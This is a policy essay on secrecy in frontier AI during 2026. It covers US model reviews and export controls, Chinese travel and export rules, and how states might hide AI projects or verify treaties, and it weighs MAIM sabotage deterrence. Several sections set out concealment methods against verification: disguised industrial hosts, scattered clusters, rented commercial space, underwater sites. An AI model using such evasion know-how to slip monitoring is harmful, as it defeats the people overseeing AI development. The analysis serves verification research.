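The government has not published the framework it uses for these reviews. VandeHei writes that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them. He says the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and he compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He mostly approves of it but could not find out why officials keep it secret.

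If he is right, the programme is less voluntary than its name suggests. A developer might obey because it wants government contracts, or because it fears harsher measures, such as the export controls imposed on Anthropic in June.

Rejecting a model restricts access to it, and hiding the rejection also conceals how capable the best American systems are, since outsiders judge that mostly by what companies release. China might then underestimate the American lead, which could help or endanger the United States depending on how China reacts. Secrecy also keeps Congress and the public uninformed, as it did during the Manhattan Project, so they cannot tell whether officials reject models for good reasons and treat competing companies alike.

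### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The bluntest of these measures was the Commerce Department's June letter barring foreign nationals from access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic temporarily disabled both. A company that sells a model over the internet cannot easily check every customer's nationality, so turning the model off may be the only quick way to be sure of complying.

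SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* describes this as the first time the United States applied export controls directly to an AI model instead of hardware, and calls the legal basis contested. Britain's AI Security Institute, an allied government body and one of the leading testers of advanced models, lost access to Mythos. According to two people who spoke to Defense One for *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5, although the agency may still have been able to use earlier versions.

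The letter restricted access to the models but did little to protect knowledge, since customers never see the weights, the code or the training methods. It could still make distillation harder, but people who open fraudulent accounts to copy a model are unlikely to be honest about their nationality. Turning the models off stopped distillation for a while, but it also cut off every customer.

The table sorts the measures by what they hold back.

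| Measure | Standing | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the cryptography findings | The companies' decision, in consultation with the government | Knowledge: the affected algorithms and the methods |
| Pauses in cryptography research | Reported requests from the NSA | Knowledge that nobody has yet |
| Clearances for cryptography work | Reported proposal | Knowledge: who may do the research and see the results |
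| First look for the NSA | Reported proposal | Knowledge: who learns of a finding first |
| Limits on customers who look for weak ciphers | Reported proposal; Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards of their own | Access to one of a model's abilities |
| Classified benchmark | Executive order of 2 June | Knowledge of what models can do |
| Review of unreleased models | Officially voluntary, under an unpublished framework | Access to the model, and knowledge of why officials rejected it |
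| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department letter, June | Access to the models |

None of these measures stops an American company or university from publishing a better way to train AI models. The government has concentrated on code-breaking and hacking, where it can identify a specific harm. It has largely let companies decide whether to publish their general methods, which they protect for commercial reasons.

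## What is China holding back in 2026?

US officials concentrated on code-breaking and hacking in 2026, while the Chinese government tried to keep hold of the people and companies that know how to build AI. In October it also proposed export controls on the technology itself. The public knows of the strictest of these measures only through journalists' unnamed sources.

### Permission to travel

Since early 2026 the Chinese government has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg's sources. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) summarises a later Bloomberg report, from 28 September, that the restrictions now cover the spouses and children of certain executives in AI and chip-making. These relatives must get Beijing's permission before going abroad,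 even for a short trip. Two sources said officials had already told several specialists about this rule. The government plans to extend the restrictions to more people over time.

Including families makes sense if officials fear that people will not come back. An executive whose spouse and children are in China has a strong reason to return from a conference.

The published law is less strict. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued new exit and entry rules on 31 July, which took effect on 15 September. The state news agency Xinhua summarises the 19 articles in *李强签署国务院令 公布《国务院关于出境入境管理的规定》* (2026). Citizens can lose the right to leave the country if they commit travel-document fraud, engage in illegal activity abroad or harm national security. They can also lose it if they break the rules on export control or technology trade in a way that might endanger China's industrial or technological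 security.

Travellers must also give a true reason when they apply to leave, so border officers could stop an engineer who described a job interview in Singapore as a holiday.

None of the grounds in Xinhua's summary requires AI staff or their families to ask permission before a trip. The published rules mostly penalise people for past acts, whereas the reported ones apply to people who have done nothing wrong. The difference may be small in practice. In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore warns that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". He expects outsiders to learn how China uses these powers only from actual cases.

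### The company that moved to Singapore

Officials had a recent example of what they feared. In spring 2025 a Chinese start-up called Manus became famous for its AI agent, a program that carries out tasks of many steps with little supervision. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine Southern Window, traces what happened next:

- In summer 2025 Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore.
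- In December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2–2.5 billion and build the agent technology into its own products. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks.
- In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.
- In August Manus announced that it was independent again.

A research institute at Fudan University in Shanghai described Manus's move as going abroad "by taking a bath", apparently meaning that the company had washed off its Chinese origins before selling itself to an American buyer.

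Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models, so Meta was mainly buying a team that knew how to make models do useful work. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and Meta could not easily have got it from documents. By blocking the sale, China stopped the team from joining Meta as a group. But the order could not undo anything Manus's engineers had explained to Meta's in the eight months between the announcement and the break-up. It also did not return the staff to China, and those who live elsewhere can still resign and join American companies individually.

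The government has since tried to intervene earlier. New State Council rules on overseas investment took effect on 1 July. Reuters' sources said officials were also investigating Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad, to see whether they had broken export-control laws.

### The talks in the summer

The same Straits Times report, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), described a more drastic idea, which was to limit foreign access to China's most advanced models. Three people told Reuters in July that the Commerce Ministry had met with technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, to discuss it. The talks covered unreleased models, and both open-weight and closed models.

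One of the sources said officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of a company's AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. Nobody had decided whether or when the limits would apply, and they might cover only future models.

Legal experts had already proposed dividing open-source AI into three tiers at a round table in May, according to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic tools, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The government would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restrict them to domestic use.

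### What the October draft would control

The government's October proposal was milder. China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued it on 16 October as Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). The draft would add 40 technologies to an existing catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. The ministries accepted comments until 15 November and do not appear to have published a final version by early December, so the new bans and licence requirements are not yet in force.

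A Commerce Ministry spokesperson explained the draft revision of China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), published by the state broadcaster 央视新闻. The draft would prohibit exports of AI that writes and alters malicious code and restrict exports of AI that helps people find software flaws. The spokesperson called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country.

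The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists other proposed bans. They cover the core technology of models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and agents that serve national defence or core government work. 荣 points out that AI chips and computing clusters appear only among the technologies that would need a licence.

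A large model trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" would need an export licence. According to 荣, so would the core technology of any model that meets one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations
- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world

The first condition probably catches few Chinese models. Developers estimate training compute as six operations per token for each weight in use. DeepSeek's V3, the base model behind R1, uses 37 billion of its weights at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about

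6 × 3.7 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 1.48 × 10<sup>13</sup> ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

which is only a thirtieth of the limit. The rescinded Biden rule on model weights used the same figure of 10<sup>26</sup>, which suited it better because American companies have far more compute.

The ranking condition would cover an efficient model that the other two conditions miss. It would also stop applying once a model fell out of the top ten, which suits secrets that lose their value within months. But its effect would depend heavily on whose ranking the government uses.

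Agents have separate limits. An agent technology would need a licence if, for example, it could break a job into a chain of at least 20 smaller tasks, splitting the job correctly at least 80% of the time and completing at least 90% of the smaller tasks. Other limits cover coordinating 60 agents at once or choosing correctly among 200 software tools. Because the limits are based on what a system can do, a company would have to test its product to know whether the rule applied, and Manus would have been an obvious candidate for such a test.

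### Using a model and receiving it

The draft distinguishes between a foreigner who uses a Chinese model and one who receives the technology behind it. The spokesperson said the deciding question is whether restricted technology leaves China. The table shows how the ministry would treat each case.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access to a restricted model through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets a customer's software send questions to the model) | Not a technology export |
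| Puts a light version on a user's own device | Not a technology export |
| Shares technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Releases restricted technology as open source | An export, with an automatic licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad | An export, which can get an automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
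| Exports prohibited technology | Forbidden |

Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0 is one of three Chinese models that 荣 names as having more than 2 trillion weights. A bank in Singapore could still use it over the internet, but Baidu would need a licence to put it on the bank's own machines, because the weights would leave China.

The Chinese approach is almost the opposite of what the US Commerce Department did in June, when it treated foreigners' use of two Anthropic models as something it could control. It is easier to apply because nobody has to check customers' nationalities. It also lets Chinese companies keep earning money abroad, as Reuters pointed out in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026).

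However, it does not prevent distillation, which requires only a model's answers. Beijing may not worry much about this while the strongest models are American and Chinese companies have more to gain from distillation than to lose. The exception for light versions is riskier in principle, because the weights are then stored on a device outside China, although a small model reveals less than a large one.

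Distillation can also carry information out of China, because a company trying to learn from a foreign model may send its own customers' data to that model. Gizmodo reported in September that the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Claude. InternetUA reports Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek sent 12.1 million requests in 14 days in July. According to Anthropic, the two companies' requests included names, email addresses and business information belonging to hundreds of users.

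### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. From 16 October until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies, even if the export has already begun. The ministry's announcement requires registration in four situations:

1. A company transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad.
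2. It licenses Chinese technology for use abroad.
3. The technology's owner, or whoever controls that owner, becomes a foreign party.
4. The ministry specifically asks for registration.

The third would have applied to a sale like Manus's. A company has to say who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at roughly what price. It must also judge for itself whether its technology is on the list.

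On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, announced the first cases. Its *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) says that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty, released their technology as open source and licensed it for use abroad. If so, the procedure took no more than six days. The account had an interest in showing that the new system worked smoothly, but a quick result is plausible when a company only has to fill in a form.

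ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls this an "approval", which is too strong. The announcement is a request for information from companies and does not require them to wait for permission. The article is right that registration did not open foreign markets to DeepSeek, whose models people outside China were already using.

Registration means officials can now learn who plans to release what before the weights go online, while they could still stop the release. They used to learn about an open release at the same time as everyone else.

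### Can a country control what it gives away?

Chinese companies have published more about their best models than most American companies have about theirs. DeepSeek, for example, published both the weights and the method for R1, and no export rule can make either secret again.

The draft rules would not apply to technology that is already public. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the business publication Caixin (财新网), adds that companies would get automatic licences for future open-source releases. 荣 concludes that the rules would have no real effect on the open versions of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, though both exceed 2 trillion weights. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has only 1.6 trillion weights but ranks in the global top ten, would be exempt for the same reason.

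The rule therefore restricts a company most when it already wants to keep its technology private. US export law has the same oddity, because it exempts anything published. But an American company can publish without telling anyone, while a Chinese company would need a licence, even an automatic one, to release restricted technology. Officials could later make that licence harder to get, or refuse it for the strongest models, as the legal experts proposed in May. An American official who tried this would face a lawsuit over prior restraint, but Chinese courts do not overturn government orders on free-speech grounds.

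In her Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke similarly argues that Beijing is not stopping the outflow but is showing that it can. That is true of future weights but less clear for ideas, because the spokesperson's examples of exports that would get automatic licences include open-source releases and joint research abroad, but not new academic papers. A researcher who wanted to publish a restricted method they had found would therefore not know whether to apply for a licence first, and some may keep quiet rather than ask.

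### Ideas and the people who carry them

Of these powers, only refusing permission to release or transfer a finished model could keep it in China. If the weights never leave, foreigners can use the model only on the company's terms. Refusal protects an idea less well, because the company's staff still know it and rivals can look for it themselves.

Travel limits do even less to protect an idea that fits into a message. In the earlier example, a secret has 500 insiders and a leak rate, L, of 0.5 a year. If 30% of the leaks happen because people travel or take jobs abroad, a complete travel ban cuts L to 0.35. If rivals rediscover the secret quickly (R = 1), its expected life grows from 8 months to about 9. If they rediscover it slowly (R = 0.1), it grows from 20 months to almost 27.

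American laboratories have much more compute than Chinese ones, so they probably already have most Chinese methods or rediscover them quickly. Methods for getting more out of fewer chips may be an exception, because Chinese developers have had more reason to look for them.

Still, a delay can be enough if the secret is outdated by the time it ends. The new exit rules allow bans of six months to three years for illegal activity abroad, counted from the person's return to China. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 2<sup>36/8</sup>, or about 23, in three years. An engineer who learned nothing new during a three-year ban would bring badly outdated methods to a foreign laboratory.

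A researcher's skills stay useful for longer than any one method. Someone who has spent years training large models knows how to spot a failing run and which experiments to try next, and a foreign employer would still find this useful after three years. Unlike secrecy rules, the travel limits and the Manus order may keep the people who would have the next idea working in China, whether or not the last one has leaked.

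The limits also keep some knowledge out of China. Chinese researchers learn from foreign colleagues at conferences abroad, and the country that is behind usually has more to learn. The limits could hurt recruitment too. Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave. Many already leave early, as the large share of Chinese graduates among leading researchers in the United States shows. A 22-year-old graduate takes no company secrets abroad and is unlikely to be on any list, but may spend the next thirty years making discoveries for an American laboratory.

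## Could a state hide a whole frontier AI project?

Most of the American and Chinese measures of 2026 are meant to keep knowledge inside publicly known projects. A government could also try to hide an entire project, so that rivals would have nothing to spy on and no reason to hurry. This is different from hiding the project's findings, because one person may be able to remember a method, but a frontier project also needs chips, electricity, buildings and staff, all of which leave traces. General Groves kept the purpose of the Manhattan Project from most of its workers, but there were no satellites then to photograph its sites.

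### The power that one cluster needs

Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how much electricity a large training cluster takes. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates its first cluster to about October 2025. The owner's securities filing gives it about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, whose servers use 210 megawatts (MW), or 1.9 kilowatts per processor. Epoch AI's *Methodology* supplies the two remaining steps. Other computing equipment adds about 14%:

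210 × 1.14 ≈ 239 MW

Cooling and other overheads add up to 40% at peak:

239 × 1.4 ≈ 335 MW

The cluster needs as much power as 280,000 average American homes, which use about 1.2 kilowatts each. By June 2026 the servers on the whole site needed about 830 MW, or roughly 1,320 MW after the same steps are applied. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the city of San Diego's average use at about 800 MW.

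These figures are capacities, and a site does not always run at full power or use all its capacity for one training run. Epoch AI's estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If the estimate for the first cluster were 1.4 times the true value, the cluster would still need about 240 MW.

A state could avoid the public grid by generating its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. That would be enough for 100,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, which need about 130 MW. Colossus 2 first ran on gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, but analysts spotted them in satellite images.

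### What satellites pick up

Epoch AI searches satellite images for cooling equipment around a building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. It then checks construction permits and company statements. On 3 December 2026 its database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and can also intercept messages, so they presumably know about more of the world's compute.

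The same approach works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in October 2023. The analysts judged that buildings had started operating when satellite images showed coloured streaks over the cooling fans, a sign that the fans were turning. A local government notice showed when another building was complete. The site now has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts at 7% of Colossus 2's. People familiar with another site, of about one gigawatt, have already talked to journalists even though it may not open until late 2027 or early 2028, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

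Neither company was trying to hide its site, and smaller sites are harder to find even when nobody hides them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe how the outward signs disappear as a data centre shrinks:

| Size, in H100s | Approximate power | What an observer sees from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on so small a building |
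| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed every smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten think that observers cannot confidently rule out a cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s if its owner works to hide it, though they expect the larger one to be difficult to conceal.

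Chip sales also limit how much a state can hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that analysts have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million chips is enough for dozens of secret projects, so a state would probably find it easier to get untraced chips than to hide the power they use.

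### Disguised, scattered or under the sea

A state could put its chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that about 20,000 H100s running continuously could train a model with 10<sup>27</sup> operations in two years. They would use 32 MW, and Parshall assumes that a host must use at least five times as much power as the chips it hides, since otherwise the increase would be noticeable. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use that much power, mostly refineries, chemical plants, steel mills and the like, so an inspector could visit all of them.

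The state could instead scatter the chips. In distributed training, each small cluster trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others only occasionally. A cluster of sixteen H100s uses about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as twenty homes, and 20,000 H100s would make 1,250 such clusters. Electricity companies have found loads this small. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at some 4,000 sites, each using about as much as one of these clusters. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by over 80%.

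Checking electricity records works better against a private group than against a government, which can tell its own utilities to keep quiet. Scattering the chips also increases the number of people who could expose the project. Suppose two people at each of the 1,250 sites know its purpose, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that nobody exposes it in two years is 0.999<sup>5000</sup>, or 0.7%. For a single site with 500 insiders, it is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 37%. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) likewise expect a very scattered project to need many accomplices, so checks on people would still be useful where inspecting buildings fails.

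Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a state could power and cool 100,000 H100s on the seabed but would struggle to repair them. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the run about every three hours. Many common faults require someone to unplug a part or clean a cable. Satellites would probably miss the heat from a working underwater site, but they could observe the shipyards and the small fleet of cable-laying vessels during construction and repairs. Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely hide a data centre underground or in a disguised industrial building than underwater.

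Parshall's hidden cluster of 20,000 H100s would have less than 2% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months, so the hidden cluster would fall further behind unless it kept growing. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If that requirement halves every eight months, a result that takes a 335 MW cluster today will need only 10 MW in about three and a half years. A state could then secretly reproduce today's frontier capabilities, though the frontier would have advanced by then.

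The most practical place to hide a project may be an ordinary commercial data centre. Epoch AI often cannot tell who is using a site it has found, because companies keep their rental agreements secret. A government could rent part of a large site through a company and train its model there. Rivals would see the building, the chillers and the power lines without learning that a state project existed.

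### Researchers who disappear

A secret project would also need some of the few people who have trained large models. Rivals might notice if several well-known researchers left their jobs in the same month, or stopped publishing or speaking at conferences. Georgy Flyorov inferred the existence of the American bomb project from a similar lack of publications.

A halt in publishing is weaker evidence of a secret project in AI today, because many company researchers have already stopped publishing for commercial reasons. A government could also leave a team at its existing company and change only what it works on. Nobody would have to move or explain a new employer, and the company could keep releasing products as cover. New staff would be harder to hide, especially if the project had to recruit them from abroad.

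### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher looked at the problem from the other side and asked how governments could verify a ban on certain AI research. He started from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s' worth of chips together outside a monitored site. His catalogue has 28 mechanisms in four groups:

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
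| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, inspections, sting operations |
| Organisations that declare themselves | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, checks before publication |
| Declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training code, watching for forbidden experiments |
| Spread of dangerous knowledge | 3 | Securing algorithms, and keeping AI models that can do research from spreading |

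Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most useful for detecting covert projects. A whistleblower needs a safe way to report and a reason to take the risk. The US financial regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Asylum for the whole family might matter more than money to someone exposing a state's secret project.

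Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit spies and follow payments for chip rentals or new staff. Interviewers can ask researchers what they have worked on since the ban began and compare their answers. Inspectors can search buildings and computers, where they may find notes, because researchers usually write down their ideas and results. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, but no country has ever done so.

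Scher considers whistleblowing, interviews and ordinary intelligence work ready to use, as well as signed statements from several employees that their organisation is obeying the rules. The statements would be easy to collect but useless against a competent cheat. Methods for checking what declared chips are doing are the least ready. Inspectors still lack a reliable way to prove what data a model was trained on or which model a chip is running. Lie detectors also need more research, and AI models that review code might miss a violation or be fooled.

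Many of the 28 mechanisms depend on the suspected country's consent. Without a treaty, a rival has little more than spies, satellites and whistleblowers. A government could also sign a treaty and secretly break it, which is why Scher treats hidden data centres as the hardest problem.

Scher distinguishes trying out an idea from proving that it works at scale. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s, and a cluster that size was enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's study. But small experiments can mislead, so researchers who want to know which ideas will improve a frontier model need a lot of compute, which is much easier to notice.

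A cheat might therefore develop a method on a few hidden chips and then use it for a training run in a declared data centre. To catch this, Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of large training runs for unpublished methods. The review would stop the cheat from using the method where most of the compute is, though it would not reveal how the cheat found it.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

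AI companies already hide part of the frontier without government help. A leading model spends months in internal use before its release, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). During that time, the company tests the model's safety and abilities, and its engineers may use it to speed up their work. In August 2025, OpenAI planned to wait months before releasing a model that had reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition. A company has even more reason to wait when a model is good at AI research, since selling access would help competitors catch up.

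Outsiders who compare released models may therefore misjudge who is ahead and by how much. If both countries keep their best models back for a while, then

true gap = gap between released models + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose China is eight months behind on released models, and American companies wait four months before releasing a model while Chinese companies wait one. The true gap is then eleven months. If Chinese companies waited six months instead, the gap would be six. CAISI's eight-month estimate could be off in either direction, and neither government can correct it without knowing what the other's companies are holding back.

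Access to internal models sometimes leaks. In July 2025 an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting office, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 models from Elon Musk's company xAI. A thief gains more from an internal model than from a released one, which is already months old.

### When AI models do the research

If AI models took over most of the research, far fewer people would have to keep the secret, so whistleblowing and interviews, two of the best ways to detect a covert project, would become less useful. Scher adds that a state would then need only compute, whereas today it also needs scarce experts. The project's electricity use would be just as visible and might increase, since chips would do work that people do now.

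However, automation would also collect more of the project's knowledge in one place. A human researcher who defects can reveal only what they know, whereas a thief who stole an AI researcher's weights could run thousands of copies of it. If the model had learned from the project's past experiments, or the thief also took its notes, those copies could draw on most of the project's knowledge.

An example with invented numbers shows how automation could make secrecy worse. Suppose a project divides 500 researchers into ten compartments, and each researcher has a 0.1% chance of leaking each year. The project can expect 0.5 leaks a year, each exposing a tenth of its secrets, for an average loss of 5% a year. Suppose automation then cuts the staff to 50, which reduces the average loss from leaks to 0.5% a year. If there is also a 10% chance each year that someone steals a model containing all the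 project's secrets, the total rises to 10.5%. In this example, automation reduces the average loss only if the yearly chance of theft is below 4.5%.

The project could lower that chance by limiting how fast data leaves its servers, which would slow the theft of a file as large as a model. It could also give each compartment its own model, but this would separate ideas that might have been useful together. In the tests that Epoch AI and others published in 2026, AI models still could not do open-ended research without people, so a project today would have to guard against both disloyal staff and stolen models.

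Automating research also hinders inspectors in some ways and helps them in others. Scher notes that automated researchers are easy to copy and harder to find than human ones, especially if they can run on ordinary computers. But a government can monitor everything an AI model writes without the legal and moral objections it would face for doing the same to a person.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

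Some strategists want to use the visibility of large projects to discourage dangerous ones. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) could dominate every other state. They think rivals would therefore rather sabotage the project than let it succeed. If every government knows this, none should attempt such a project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

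Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM depends on acting first. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would begin with warnings or limited sabotage and could escalate to cyberattacks or even missile strikes on data centres. The clearest trigger would be a project in which AI models develop their successors without human help.

Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states cannot watch one another well enough for MAIM to work. In his view, chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a new algorithm can matter as much. Spies might also fail to report a breakthrough in time, because it comes too fast or happens at one of many scattered laboratories. A state could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Arnold adds that the spying MAIM requires looks much like stealing a rival's technology,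 so it could itself start a conflict.

Arnold's main example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. This is weaker support for his view than it seems, because DeepSeek had already published part of its method and shown a preview of the model, so the officials mostly overlooked public information. Still, officials who missed a project that its developers were advertising could certainly miss one that a state was hiding.

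False alarms may be the greater danger. Suppose that one large project in twenty is a real bid for superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies correctly flag 90% of those but also 10% of the harmless ones. The chance that a flagged project is dangerous is

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

so two out of three alarms are false. A government that considered a missed project ten times as bad as a needless attack would still attack whenever the chance was above 1 in 11, or 9%. It would be acting rationally and would usually hit the wrong target.

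Other critics share the concern. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* calls the proposal's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that great powers would recognise the critical threshold in time.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. In their view, states will spy on each other and prepare sabotage anyway, so they should at least agree on warnings, limited first steps and inspections. They also argue that frontier data centres are too large and hot to move underground easily. They expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave rivals time to act.

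They are right that the incentive to attack exists without their proposal, and inspections would reduce false alarms. But their reply does not show that states can tell a dangerous project from a harmless one today. A satellite can measure a data centre's cooling equipment, but it cannot show whether the company is using the chips inside to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. The months rivals have to react also start when the research does, and rivals may find out much later if the company does not release its models.

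The threat of sabotage gives a state another reason to hide its project. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that burying or fortifying data centres would take time and money, and would show the state's rivals that it meant to race ahead. That is plausible for a new underground complex, which takes years to dig. A secret project in a rented part of a commercial data centre would not reveal this intention, and an attack on it would also hit the businesses that use the rest of the building.

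## Why would a state reveal part of what it knows?

Even a secretive government has reasons to reveal some of what it has, because a project that nobody knows about cannot deter rivals or attract recruits. Partial disclosure means deliberately revealing some knowledge or capability while withholding the rest. Governments often reveal what a technology achieves and hide how it works. The table gives an example of each of five motives. The last example was a company's decision, though governments have since adopted the same idea.

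| Motive | Case | Revealed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| To deter | Stealth aircraft, 1980 | The United States could build aircraft that radar barely detects | Their shape and materials |
| To reassure | Locks on nuclear weapons, 1962 | Some American weapons would not work without a code | The design of the locks |
| To let defenders prepare | A flaw in Windows, 2017 | The flaw itself, to Microsoft | How the NSA had used it |
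| To limit what others may say | The Smyth Report, 1945 | The physics of the bomb and the main ways of making its material | Weapon design and most of the metallurgy |
| To recruit people and spread standards | DeepSeek's R1, 2025 | The weights and the training method | The training data |

### Showing strength

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, but it deters nobody because the Soviets have not yet told anyone about it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the film to introduce a real problem, which is that some military capabilities work only while the enemy does not understand them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret because it feared the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually gave the secret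 away, the Soviets responded, and the Americans needed years to recover some of the ability.

Green and Long, both political scientists, think a government deciding whether to reveal a capability should ask whether it could replace the capability if it lost it, and how easily the rival could counter it. CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet military command, was hard to replace and easy to counter, so the United States had good reason to hide it. In 1983, however, the United States revealed recordings of Soviet air defence radio to expose Moscow's false account of how a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. The Americans had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their procedures. Green and Long's longer article, *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019), concludes that states are more likely to reveal a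 capability when they could duplicate it and when the rival may be unable to respond.

A government can sometimes avoid choosing between disclosure and secrecy by revealing what a technology does but not how it works. In August 1980 the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that American engineers could make aircraft almost invisible to radar. The first such combat aircraft, the F-117, entered service in 1983, but the government did not show it to the public until 1988. Green and Long report that the United States also fed misleading details to Soviet spies, and that in 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth.

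The announcement gave away less than it might seem to. Mahnken (2020) notes in *Selective Disclosure* that an American aviation magazine had reported the first stealth contracts in June 1975, so the Soviets already knew the research existed. Stealth also threatened the value of the radar and missiles on which they had spent enormous sums, and Mahnken argues that a state can reveal a weapon to make a rival spend money on defences. He even suggests revealing projects that turned out to be dead ends. An AI laboratory could do something similar by publicising a method that works only in small models, since rivals would have to use compute to find out that it fails in large ones.

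Brown's timing is harder to explain. President Carter was running for re-election against an opponent who called him weak on defence, and critics accused the administration of giving away a military secret for votes. Brown said that leaks had already made the secret impossible to keep. Even in this standard example of disclosure as a deterrent, deterrence was at most one of several motives.

### What it costs to reveal a capability

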